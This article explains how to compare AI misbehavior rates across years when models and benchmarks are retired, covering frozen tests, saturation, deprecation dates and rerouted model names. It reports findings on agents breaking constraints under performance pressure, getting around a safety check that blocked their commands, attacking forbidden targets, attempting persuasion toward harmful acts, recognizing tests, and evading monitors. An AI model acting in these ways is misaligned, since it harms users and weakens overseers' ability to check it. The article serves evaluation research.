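# Comparing AI misbehavior over time when benchmarks and models are retired

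## What a comparison over time has to hold fixed

Language models sometimes deceive their users, break limits set for them, or give help that their developer forbids. Developers and outside researchers run tests to count how often this happens. These tests can compare models that are available at the same time, but comparing this year's models with those of three years ago is harder. Developers replace a test once new models score near the top of it, and they withdraw models within a few years of release. Someone who asks whether models misbehave more or less than they used to may therefore have neither the old test nor the old models.

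NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". The document was open for comment until March 2026.

### How a misbehavior test works

A misbehavior test starts from a set of prompts or simulated tasks. For example, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests AI agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps on their own, in scenarios where a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Each scenario has one variant that directly instructs the agent to reach the outcome and another that only applies pressure through a performance indicator, so that breaking the constraint is the agent's own choice. Across the twelve models tested, violation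 rates ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most were at or above 25%.

The *misbehavior rate* is the share of test cases in which a model does what the test counts as wrong. A model that breaks the constraint in 30 of 120 cases has a rate of 25%. Models answer differently from one run to the next, so testers usually run each case several times.

Besides the prompts, the measured rate also depends on the harness and the grader. The *harness* is the software around the model during the test, including its tools, instructions and limits, such as a simulated mailbox and a cap of fifty steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The *grader* is the person, classifier or language model that decides whether an answer counts as misbehavior. Often it is a second language model that checks the record of the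 run against written criteria.

Tests become less useful for comparison as they reach *saturation*, the point at which the best models score so near the limit that the test no longer distinguishes them. On a misbehavior test, the limit is normally a rate of zero. If three models misbehave in 0, 1 and 1 of 500 cases, they may still differ a good deal in situations that the test leaves out. A low rate can also come from *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. For example, a model might remark in its written reasoning that an invoice looks staged, and then handle the invoice correctly. The absence of such a remark proves little about whether the model recognized the test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network for AI measurement, warns that a model may be aware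 of a test without writing so.

### What a model's name refers to

A trained model is made of *weights*, stored numbers that anyone with a copy and the right software can run. A laboratory that saved a copy of the weights in 2023 can run the same model in 2026, whatever the developer has done since. Anyone may download and keep the weights of an *open-weight model*, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The developers of most of the best-known models keep the weights private, and outsiders send requests over the internet to a model name.

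The same model name can refer to different versions over time. A *snapshot* is a version, usually dated, that its developer says will not change, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. An *alias* is a name that the developer can point at a different version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the shorter `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot. Anthropic dropped the dates from the next generation on, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot even though it looks just like the older alias. OpenAI's `chat-latest` is an alias by design. OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to it on 24 June and 6 August 2026, so a researcher who tested `chat-latest` in early June and again in late August would have tested different versions under one name.

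*Deprecation* is the notice that a developer will withdraw a model, and *retirement* is the date after which requests to it fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company gave notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and set its retirement for 30 November. OpenAI's *Deprecations* calls retirement "shutdown".

### The four things to hold fixed

Let R(M, p, c, g) be the misbehavior rate of model M with prompts p, running conditions c and grader g. The quantity of interest is R(new, p, c, g) − R(old, p, c, g). The prompts, running conditions and grader have to stay the same, because otherwise the difference mixes a change in the models with a change in the test. The earlier model also has to remain accessible for as long as someone may need to measure its rate again.

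**Prompts.** Comparisons should generally use identical prompts, because a more tempting scenario will usually raise any model's misbehavior rate. NAAIMES says graders and scoring criteria should always match across models, but it allows testers to fit the prompt to the model when they want to measure the most it can do. That exception is for tests of ability, and the network's guide does not cover tests of how models tend to behave. The exception seems much weaker for misbehavior rates, because rewriting a scenario may change how tempting it is. Even identical prompts may create different situations, however, if a newer model has seen an old prompt in its training data or recognizes it as a test.

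The **running conditions** include the harness, the settings and the service through which the model answers. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted that reasoning effort, the amount of working-out before an answer, now defaults to medium. A tester who leaves that setting alone for every model may be comparing different amounts of reasoning without noticing. Other differences are beyond the tester's control. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 on reject any non-default value for temperature, the setting that governs how random the answers are, so a test that fixed the temperature at zero cannot run on them unchanged. Anthropic guarantees that a snapshot's weights stay fixed, but it may change the safety classifiers, request routing and sampling logic around them, and it acknowledges that such updates occasionally alter behavior a little. The classifiers matter most for a misbehavior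 test, because a new filter that blocks forbidden answers could lower a model's measured misbehavior rate even if its weights are unchanged.

**Grader.** A score can change greatly while the model stays the same. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published computations. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others were impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic changed the grading and the harness together, so the case doesn't show how much each contributed. CORE-Bench measures ability, and misbehavior is often harder to grade than a number. In a test with simulated flight bookings, the same model found a loophole in the airline's policy that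 served the customer better than the expected answer, and the test counted this as a failure. A grader designed to detect broken rules might classify it as misbehavior, while another might classify it as good service.

Grading errors affect some models more than others. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found tasks in its own test that instructed agents to reach a stated score but gave credit only for exceeding it. Models that followed the instruction lost points to models that ignored it. Fixing such an error changes some scores much more than others, so testers can't correct older results by subtracting a constant. Graders that are themselves language models also have retirement dates, and testing services close too. OpenAI will shut down its Evals platform on 30 November 2026, along with the graders it documented for that platform.

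**Access to the earlier model.** If the prompts, running conditions and grader all stay the same, the old model's recorded score is enough for the comparison. If any of them changes, someone has to run the old model again. Saved transcripts of the old model's answers are a partial substitute, because a new grader can score them, but they don't help when the prompt is new. This is one reason to keep full logs, as NAAIMES advises. Anthropic lists the loss of models for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the drawbacks of retiring them.

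A *frozen test* is one whose prompts, harness, settings and grader are kept unchanged so that testers can run it again later. For example, they might store 300 scenarios along with the grading model's weights. A known past model's score on a frozen test is a *fixed baseline*. If a 2023 model misbehaved in 30% of those scenarios, testers compare every later model's rate with that 30%.

### Three models and two tests

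Most published results come from tests that were not held fixed, or from a series in which one test replaced another. The table shows invented rates for three models, A, B and C, in order of release. A and B were run on the old test, and B and C on the new one.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | – |
| B | 20% | 30% |
| C | – | 15% |

Model B misbehaves in 20% of cases on the old test and 30% on the new one, so the two tests do not share a scale, and subtracting C's 15% on the new test from A's 40% on the old one does not measure the improvement. A and C can be compared only through B. Using models or prompts that two tests share to estimate what a score on one would have been on the other is called *linking*. C's rate on the new test is half of B's. If that ratio also held on the old test, C would have scored 10% there. If the 15-point gap between them held instead,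 C would have scored 5%. Both estimates are well below A's 40%, but the size of the improvement depends on an assumption that one shared model is not enough to test.

Now suppose that B's developer retires it before the new test exists, so the 30% disappears from the table. That leaves 40% and 20% on the old test and 15% on the new one, which isn't enough to tell whether C behaves better or worse than A. The new test might be so gentle that A would have scored 10% on it. If B were Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers would have until 30 November 2026 to finish the new test and run B on it through Anthropic's own service. After that, they could still fill one of the blanks in the table by giving C the old test, if its prompts, harness and grader survive, or by giving A the new test, if someone can still run A.

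### Shifting baselines

People who lack an old reference point can lose sight of a long decline, a problem known in fisheries science as shifting baseline syndrome. The biologist Daniel Pauly (1995), in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, described how each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks it first met as normal and measures later losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk further, but that generation takes the smaller stocks as normal and the total loss goes unnoticed. Later researchers looked for the effect by asking people of different ages or years of experience about the same environment. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, collected 73 such studies. Of the 64 measures that pointed clearly one way, 55 showed older people holding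 the higher baseline. This count ignores the size of each result, and Soga and Gaston suspect that some fisheries studies that found no effect were never published.

Institutions can do the same thing in writing. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions to Scotland* has the example of *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*

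[Correction: the unfinished paragraph just above, beginning "Institutions can do the same thing in writing", is a drafting error. Delete it; the paragraph below replaces it.]

Institutions can do the same thing in writing. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* gives the example of the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea where historical records show vast ecological changes since the early nineteenth century. In 2012 the UK's Joint Nature Conservation Committee based its restoration goals for the area on the previous ten years of data, and so ignored two centuries of loss.

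A *predecessor comparison* compares a new model only with the one it replaces, as when a developer reports that its new model deceives users about as often as the last one did. Suppose a rate starts at 5% and rises by two percentage points with each of six releases. Every report can truthfully describe a small change, even though the rate ends at 17%. A reader can calculate the total change if all the reports give rates from the same frozen test, but not if the developer changed the test along the way or reported only that the results were "similar".

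People who read such reports may come to accept 17% as normal, but this is a hypothesis that the fisheries studies do not settle. Model generations last months, so one person sees many of them, and the forgetting would have to happen within a career. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same current rate, one alongside the predecessor's rate and the other alongside a fixed baseline from years earlier, and asking both whether the current rate is acceptable. They could also ask people who began working with models in different years what rate they consider normal.

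A fixed baseline would give all these readers the same starting point, but it doesn't show what behavior is acceptable. In Pauly's case the earlier state was also the richer one, but older models were not necessarily better. One may have scored 2% on a test of fraud because it lacked the ability to carry out a fraud, and another may have scored 60% because nobody had trained it to refuse. A successor that scores 30% has half the second model's rate and may still be unfit for use. That depends on how much harm each case does and how often such situations arise in practice, neither of which the baseline measures.

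## Finding out which past models can still be tested

A fixed baseline requires an earlier model, but most well-known models from 2023 and 2024 can no longer be queried. Anyone planning a comparison should therefore list the models they can still test before choosing a test. Making this list takes four steps.

1. List the snapshots wanted by their exact names. "GPT-4o" is too vague, because OpenAI released several snapshots under that name and gave them different shutdown dates.
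2. Look up each snapshot on its developer's retirement page, then send it a short request to confirm. The pages contain mistakes: OpenAI lists `gpt-4-1106-preview` under two shutdown dates, 26 March and 23 October 2026.
3. Check the cloud companies that resell the model, since some of them set their own dates.
4. Mark each model as callable, preserved but closed, open-weight or unknown.

*Callable* means outsiders can still send the model requests, and the entry should include the date access ends. *Preserved but closed* means the developer says it keeps the weights but offers no access, as with most of Anthropic's retired models. *Unknown* means the model is retired and its weights may or may not survive. OpenAI and Google don't state on their retirement pages whether they keep old weights, so their retired models are marked *unknown* unless another source confirms it either way.

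A model may be available only to some users. OpenAI restricted `gpt-4-0314`, the first GPT-4 snapshot, to existing users on 10 January 2024, more than two years before shutting it down. On 18 September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. A new research group may therefore be unable to run a model that an older group still can, and collaborating with such a group may be the only way to test it. Some models also remain available after they are retired. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but announced in February that the model would stay available to paying Claude users and, by request, through its API, the programming interface that most tests use. OpenAI's sales team offers some customers dedicated capacity to keep running a model after its shutdown date.

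A retirement announcement may apply only to the chat product. For example, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left it available to developers through its API (OpenAI, 2026).

### Cloud services with their own dates

The retirement dates Anthropic publishes apply to its API, to Claude Platform on AWS and to Microsoft Foundry. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own schedules for the same models, so a Claude model that Anthropic has retired may still be available there.

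Resellers can also withdraw a model before its developer does. According to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* from Change Radar, a service that monitors providers' notices, Microsoft's Azure set 31 March 2026 as the end of standard GPT-4o deployments and began upgrading them automatically on 9 March. It moved the date for other deployment types to 1 October. OpenAI planned to serve the oldest GPT-4o snapshot until 23 October.

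Even a single company may retire the same model on different dates on different platforms. The May 2025 version of Google's *Model versions and lifecycle*, which covers its cloud platform, gave 5 February 2026 as the retirement date for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google shut the model down on the separate Gemini API on 1 June 2026. A model that is still available from a reseller can be tested, but the filters and default settings there may differ from those used for the original result.

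### How much notice developers give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialized variants, such as those for coding. Models with "preview" in their names may get as little as two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI has often given previews more than the minimum, including three months each for GPT-4.5 preview and o1-preview.

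Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, but every notice from December 2025 to September 2026 was between 60 and 62 days. For models without a retirement date, Anthropic publishes a date before which it will not retire them, which seems to fall about a year after release.

Google promises advance notice of shutdowns but does not say how many days. Its *Gemini deprecations* page lists only the earliest possible shutdown dates, and the changes to Gemini 2.5 Pro's date show how hard these are to plan around. In June 2026 the listed date was 16 October. On 18 September Google wrote that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. On 2 November it deprecated 2.5 Pro after all, with effect from 1 December, according to the copy of its announcement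 in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. The final date was six weeks later than the one listed in June, but researchers who had relied on the September statement had 29 days to finish.

Sixty days' notice is enough time to run an existing test on a model before it is retired, but probably not enough to design a new test, check its grader and run it. It is therefore better to choose a baseline model well before the notice arrives.

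### How long models have lasted

The table gives each model's public lifetime on its developer's own API. A lifetime starts on the date in the snapshot's name, which is sometimes a few days before public release, or on the release date if the name has no full date. It ends when the model is shut down or when Google starts sending the model's requests to another model.

| Model | Start | End | Lifetime | Final notice |
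|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0314 | March 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 36 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4-0613 | June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4o, first snapshot | May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4.5 preview | February 2025 | 14 July 2025 | under 5 months | 3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | 5 January 2026 (general access) | 22 months | 6 months |
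| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months | 62 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 months | 103 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 17 months | 29 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | November 2025 | 9 March 2026 | under 4 months | 11 days |
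| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 weeks | none |

Model lifetimes seem to be getting shorter at OpenAI and Anthropic. The two GPT-4 snapshots from 2023 lasted three years or more, whereas GPT-5's lifetime is 16 months. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, will last about as long, since OpenAI announced on 1 October 2026 that it would shut the model down on 1 April 2027. The table covers only some models, though, and a developer could still keep a current model available for longer.

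Gemini 3.7 Flash is the most worrying entry for a tester. Google released it as generally available, a status that normally suggests stability, and replaced it eight weeks later. Google announced the replacement in its release notes on the day it happened, with no earlier warning there. A group that had chosen the model as a baseline in September could not have rerun its tests on it in November.

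### Which years are already out of reach

The oldest general text model that each developer still serves indicates which years' models can still be tested. TecAdmin (2026), a website for system administrators, compiled a calendar of coming retirements from the three developers' pages on 13 November 2026. The findings below draw on that calendar and those pages.

| Developer | Oldest callable in mid-November 2026 | Oldest after the dates already announced for this winter |
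|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | GPT-5.1 (November 2025) |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025); by request, Claude Opus 3 (February 2024) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025); by request, Claude Opus 3 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash (June 2025), past users only | possibly Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (July 2025) |

OpenAI's API offers nothing from 2023 or earlier, and OpenAI will retire its last general models from 2024 on 14 January 2027. Anthropic's own API no longer offers the company's models from 2023, 2024 or early 2025, except Claude Opus 3. Google's API no longer offers the company's models from 2023, 2024 or the first five months of 2025. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is uncertain because Google listed 16 October 2026 as its earliest shutdown date but did not include it in the November notice.

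As of mid-November 2026, a three-year comparison of closed models from any one of the three companies is impossible on these services. A two-year comparison is possible with OpenAI's models until mid-January, and with Anthropic's for those granted access to Claude Opus 3. Open-weight models from the missing years still run, but their training and safeguards were different, so their scores don't show how GPT-4 or Claude 2 would have behaved.

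### Names that lead to a different model

A successful request doesn't prove that the intended model answered it. The most familiar cause of a mismatch is an alias, a name that the developer can point at a different model. Google pointed `gemini-flash-latest` at Gemini 3 Flash preview in January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Users can expect a name containing "latest" to change models, but in November 2024 Google also moved the plain name `gemini-1.5-flash` to a newer version, `gemini-1.5-flash-002`. If an old study reports only an alias, a reader can sometimes identify the version by comparing the test date with the developer's release notes. A study that gives neither a snapshot nor a test date leaves its baseline model unidentified.

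Rerouting is harder to notice because it affects model names that look fixed. On 6 May 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and began sending it requests meant for the previous preview, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`. In late June, it redirected both names to the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's list of retirements gives the March preview's shutdown date as 2 December 2025, so someone relying on that list alone would think the model was available for almost seven months longer than it was.

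Since March 2026, Google has also sent requests for Gemini 3 Pro preview to 3.1 Pro preview. On 8 October, it redirected 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. According to Releasebot, requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` will go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December, and those for `gemini-2.5-flash` will go to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

Suppose a researcher measures misbehavior rates for `gemini-2.5-pro` and `gemini-3.8-flash` in January 2027, but Gemini 3.8 Flash answers every request. The two rates will be about equal, and the researcher may conclude that behavior hasn't changed since 2025. Rerouting requests from a retired model to a newer one makes sense for a company whose app would otherwise stop working, but an error is much safer for a tester. Anthropic lets requests to retired models fail, and Google's cloud platform typically returns a "not found" error.

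To catch a substitution, testers can store the model name that the service returns with each answer and check the release notes for the day of the run. The bill may also help, because Google will charge the rerouted 2.5 requests at the new model's rates. Some old tests may fail visibly because the newer Gemini models no longer accept sampling settings such as temperature, or prompts in which the tester has written the start of the model's answer. A test that uses neither could finish without any visible problem.

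### Studies that lost a model

On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end support for Codex, its family of code-writing models, that Thursday. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers on the preprint server arXiv that had mentioned Codex in their abstracts since August 2021. The count leaves out papers published elsewhere, but it may include papers whose results didn't depend on the model. After criticism, OpenAI offered researchers access by application for a limited time. Its retirement page now lists a second shutdown date of 4 January 2024 for the main Codex model, `code-davinci-002`, which is consistent with such an extension.

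AI Snake Oil also warned that OpenAI maintained snapshots of its newer models for only three months, which would have left little hope of reproducing work on GPT-4. The first GPT-4 snapshot actually lasted three years, and notice periods have improved. The underlying complaint still holds, though, because a company decides when other people's experiments can no longer be repeated.

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prompts in seven African languages could get models to give harmful help. xAI withdrew Grok-3 and Grok-4 during the work, and the team could report only the results it already had for those models. These lacked isiXhosa, so the main comparison leaves that language out for every model and averages the other six.

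The omission affects results for models from developers other than xAI. On one set of translated harmful prompts, Claude Sonnet 5 failed to refuse 53% of the isiXhosa requests, more than in any other language. Most of those answers were off-target, and 9% gave the harmful help. Its average rate of failing to refuse was 23% across English and all seven African languages, and would be 19% without isiXhosa. The retirement of one developer's models can therefore change another developer's results if a study keeps only the cases that all of its models completed.

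The **Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE)** measures how often a model tries to talk someone into a belief or an act, whether or not it succeeds. For *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), Kowal, Timm and colleagues wrote 600 statements, 100 of which promote plainly harmful acts such as torture or mass murder. They instructed each model to argue for a statement in conversation with a simulated user, and GPT-4o judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade.

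The Gemini 2.5 Pro model on Google's cloud service changed twice while the team was designing its test. The team got results for the March preview, the May preview and the June release, which it tested on 4 August 2025. The May preview attempted persuasion very often on extreme topics. In the June release, the rate of attempts was about 50 percentage points lower on physical violence and the sexual assault of minors. The three-way comparison used a slightly older set of statements, but the team found this made a negligible difference.

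Kowal and colleagues had reported their findings to Google and credit part of the improvement to that. The comparison can't show how much their report contributed, because Google may have changed the model for other reasons too. The size of the gap matters more than its cause for later comparisons, because a 2026 model could look much safer than "Gemini 2.5 Pro" or no safer at all, depending on which of three versions released within three months is the baseline. Nobody can now retest the two previews through Google's API.

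APE is also a good test case for the inventory because the paper lists twelve models from five developers. Their availability on the developers' own services in mid-November 2026 was as follows:

| Models tested in APE | Mark |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B | open-weight |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini | callable until 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4o | callable until 14 January 2027, except the first snapshot |
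| o3 | callable until 11 December 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June release | callable by past users until 1 December 2026 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 | preserved but closed |
| o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash | unknown |

The team reached the Claude and Gemini models through Google's cloud platform, so anyone repeating the study should check the retirement dates there before ruling those models out. The list of models doesn't give a snapshot for GPT-4o, so it's unclear whether the version tested is still running. The team also trained a version of GPT-4o to drop its refusals, and OpenAI shuts down customized versions along with the model they came from. Unless a reseller keeps some of the others running, only Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B will be available to rerun after 14 January 2027, less than two years after the study.

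## Why safety tests are withdrawn and what replaces them

A developer may have stopped publishing results for the tests it ran on an old model, even if that model can still be used. OpenAI replaced or dropped several tests between August 2025 and September 2026, and gave its reasons in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

### OpenAI's tests from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

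OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two tests of disallowed content, meaning answers that the company's policies forbid, such as hateful material or advice on breaking the law. Recent models scored almost perfectly on the older one, the standard evaluation. OpenAI called it "relatively saturated" and planned to stop publishing it soon. The newer one, Production Benchmarks, uses longer conversations that resemble real ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI made it harder so that scores would fall and differences between models would show.

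On the standard evaluation, gpt-5-thinking and its predecessor o3 differed slightly on personal data, which OpenAI attributed to noise. On Production Benchmarks, the faster model, gpt-5-main, did significantly worse than its predecessor GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, and significantly better on two kinds of illicit advice. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual-exploitation failures and judged them low in severity.

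The same card includes StrongReject, a test that adds known *jailbreaks*, wording meant to get around a model's refusals, to disallowed requests. Across four categories, gpt-5-thinking failed on 0.1% to 0.5% of prompts and o3 on 0.5% to 1.5%. The faster models, gpt-5-main and GPT-4o, failed on 1.9% to 6.6%, so only the two reasoning models were close to a perfect score.

By March 2026, when OpenAI published its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it had replaced StrongReject with a harder test in which an attacker adapts over several turns. OpenAI describes a large improvement on the new test from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and a smaller one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. This comparison starts at GPT-5.1, so it doesn't show how the new results relate to the StrongReject scores of GPT-5 and o3.

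The card also includes simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, which OpenAI introduced shortly before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant. A simulated user responds to the model, and the grader checks every message the model writes, while OpenAI's standard tests grade only the last one. One bad message among twenty counts as a 5% failure rate in the new test, but a test of the final message would pass or fail the whole conversation.

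A pilot in the same card used ordinary traffic. OpenAI took anonymized conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite the last answer, and estimated how often the new answers would break each policy. The estimate for harassment was 0.0466%, or about one answer in 2,100. This method is closer to everyday use than a set of hard prompts, but OpenAI notes that traffic drifts over time. Next year's estimate could change because users ask for different things.

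OpenAI also decided to drop the Anti-Scheming and Memory parts of another test suite, as it explained in a section updated on 24 April 2026. These parts measure how well a second model, the monitor, can work out what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning, not how often the model misbehaves. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of harmless cases it correctly does not flag. It can fall because the reasoning has become harder to read, because the monitor is weak, or because the grader's labels are wrong.

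GPT-5.4 Thinking scored lower than GPT-5 Thinking on both parts. OpenAI reviewed examples by hand and attributed much of the drop to grading. In Anti-Scheming, the monitor checked for anything suspicious while the grader checked for one particular failure, so the monitor lost points for flagging other suspicious behavior. In Memory, the model's reasoning often mentioned a planted hint and seemed to use it. The monitor flagged this, but the grader found no effect on the final answer and counted the flag as a false alarm. OpenAI plans to leave both parts out until it has corrected versions.

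The explanation is a good reason to distrust the two scores, though it leaves some doubt about why they fell. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.4 wrote much shorter reasoning on these two parts, which gives a monitor less to read. It also says it can't rule out cases where the model overstated its use of the hint. People are also more likely to find faults in a test when its result is unwelcome, because they look harder. OpenAI has since applied the same scrutiny to welcome results. In September it examined two monitoring scores on which its newest model did slightly better, traced part of the difference to similar grading mismatches, and concluded that neither was a meaningful improvement.

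OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes that newest model. In it, OpenAI withdrew two tests of *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI said recent models had saturated the tests. The way it built them may have contributed to the saturation, since it had written in March that its prompt-injection test cases came from the same data it used for training.

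OpenAI introduced their replacement with GPT-5.6. It uses attacks from an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Astra resisted 99.79% of the hidden instructions, up from 96.23%. On a companion test, where users openly try to override a developer's instructions, it resisted 99.99%, and OpenAI already calls that test saturated. Gray Swan, an outside company, ran 1,810 attacks of its own and still found a clear difference between models. Given fifteen attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 27.0%.

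| Area | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | Standard evaluation; Production Benchmarks | Production Benchmarks; pilot on ordinary traffic | Production Benchmarks |
| Jailbreaks | StrongReject | Adaptive attacker over several turns | Adaptive attacker; fixed set of machine-written attacks |
| Prompt injection | Browsing, tool-calling and coding tests | Connectors and function-calling tests | GPT-Red attacks; Gray Swan attacks |

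Only Production Benchmarks appears in all three columns, but a test can change while keeping its name. This one now covers a model's actions as well as its answers. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare the new scores with those from earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. It printed fresh scores for some earlier models in the same table to allow comparison.

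Even small revisions to a test can change a model's score. One test in the Astra card checks whether an agent tries to get around Auto-review, a safety check that has just blocked its command. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs in the version published on 3 September. Later that month, OpenAI slightly revised this test and four others and ran GPT-5.6 Sol again, and its rate rose to 7.3%. Because OpenAI scored this older model on both versions, readers can see that the revised test was more demanding.

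### What counts as saturated

OpenAI's cards use "saturated" without a numerical threshold. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines the term by two conditions: the best models' scores are too close together to distinguish statistically, and those scores are near the highest the test allows in practice. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls the test *stagnated*. For example, five models that all score about 30% may be stuck on the same problem, and a new kind of model could cause scores to spread out again.

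Their index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the uncertainty of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m}

S = exp(−R²)

S ranges from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues set m, which represents the size of the test, to the square root of the number of items so that a few very large tests don't dominate the results.

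This choice has a large effect on S. Suppose a test has 400 items and the top five scores run from 95% down to 93%. With m = 20, S is about 0.93, in the highest of the paper's five bands. With m = 400, S is about 0.24, in the second lowest. When Akhtar and colleagues made this substitution across their whole sample, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same band, although their order changed little. The ranking of tests therefore depends less on this choice than any count of saturated tests does.

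Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation. The index measures only how close the top scores are to each other, so some of the 29 may have stagnated. The benchmarks cover areas such as knowledge, reasoning, coding and factual accuracy, so the results may not fully apply to misbehavior tests.

Older tests tended to be more saturated, and larger tests less so. The share of saturated tests rose from 43% among those under two years old to 55% among those over five. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when all the factors were analyzed together. Keeping test questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 tests were private, so the analysis could easily have missed a real benefit.

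### Why a misbehavior rate near zero is ambiguous

Akhtar and colleagues argue that saturation can be good news, because a valid test of a clearly defined skill may saturate when models master it. A misbehavior rate near zero is harder to interpret. The model may behave well in general, have learned to refuse one style of prompt, or recognize the test. A filter may also stop the prompts before they reach the model. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) tested 14 models with harmful requests, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores because their services' filters had blocked every prompt.

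A model can also score zero on one test and misbehave on a seemingly similar one. OpenAI gave agents extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. In the same card, OpenAI includes results from a different simulation, written by the UK's AI Security Institute. Astra took malicious actions against simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 of those runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so its rate in real work could differ from both figures.

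The size of a test limits how much a clean result can prove. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, calculates this limit. Suppose a model's true failure rate is either p or half of p, and the model passes all n prompts. The odds in favor of the higher rate should then be multiplied by

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. For a test this size, if p is 1%, Λ is about 0.07, so a reader who first thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 7%. If p is 0.1%, Λ is 0.77 and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%. A clean result on a test this size is therefore good evidence about common failures but weak evidence about rare ones.

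More prompts help only if they can still provoke misbehavior. Kaur also gives a general version of the formula, based on how often a test elicits harm from a worse model and from a better one. If an outdated test elicits almost no harm from either, Λ stays near 1, and a thousand more prompts of the same kind add almost no evidence.

### When a larger sample restores the signal

Some tests that look saturated are just too small to show whether models still differ. On StrongReject's prompts about non-violent crime, o3 failed 1.5% of the time and gpt-5-thinking failed 0.5%. OpenAI described the two models as generally "on par" on StrongReject, but if the gap is real, the newer model fails a third as often on these prompts.

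The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of prompts each model needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

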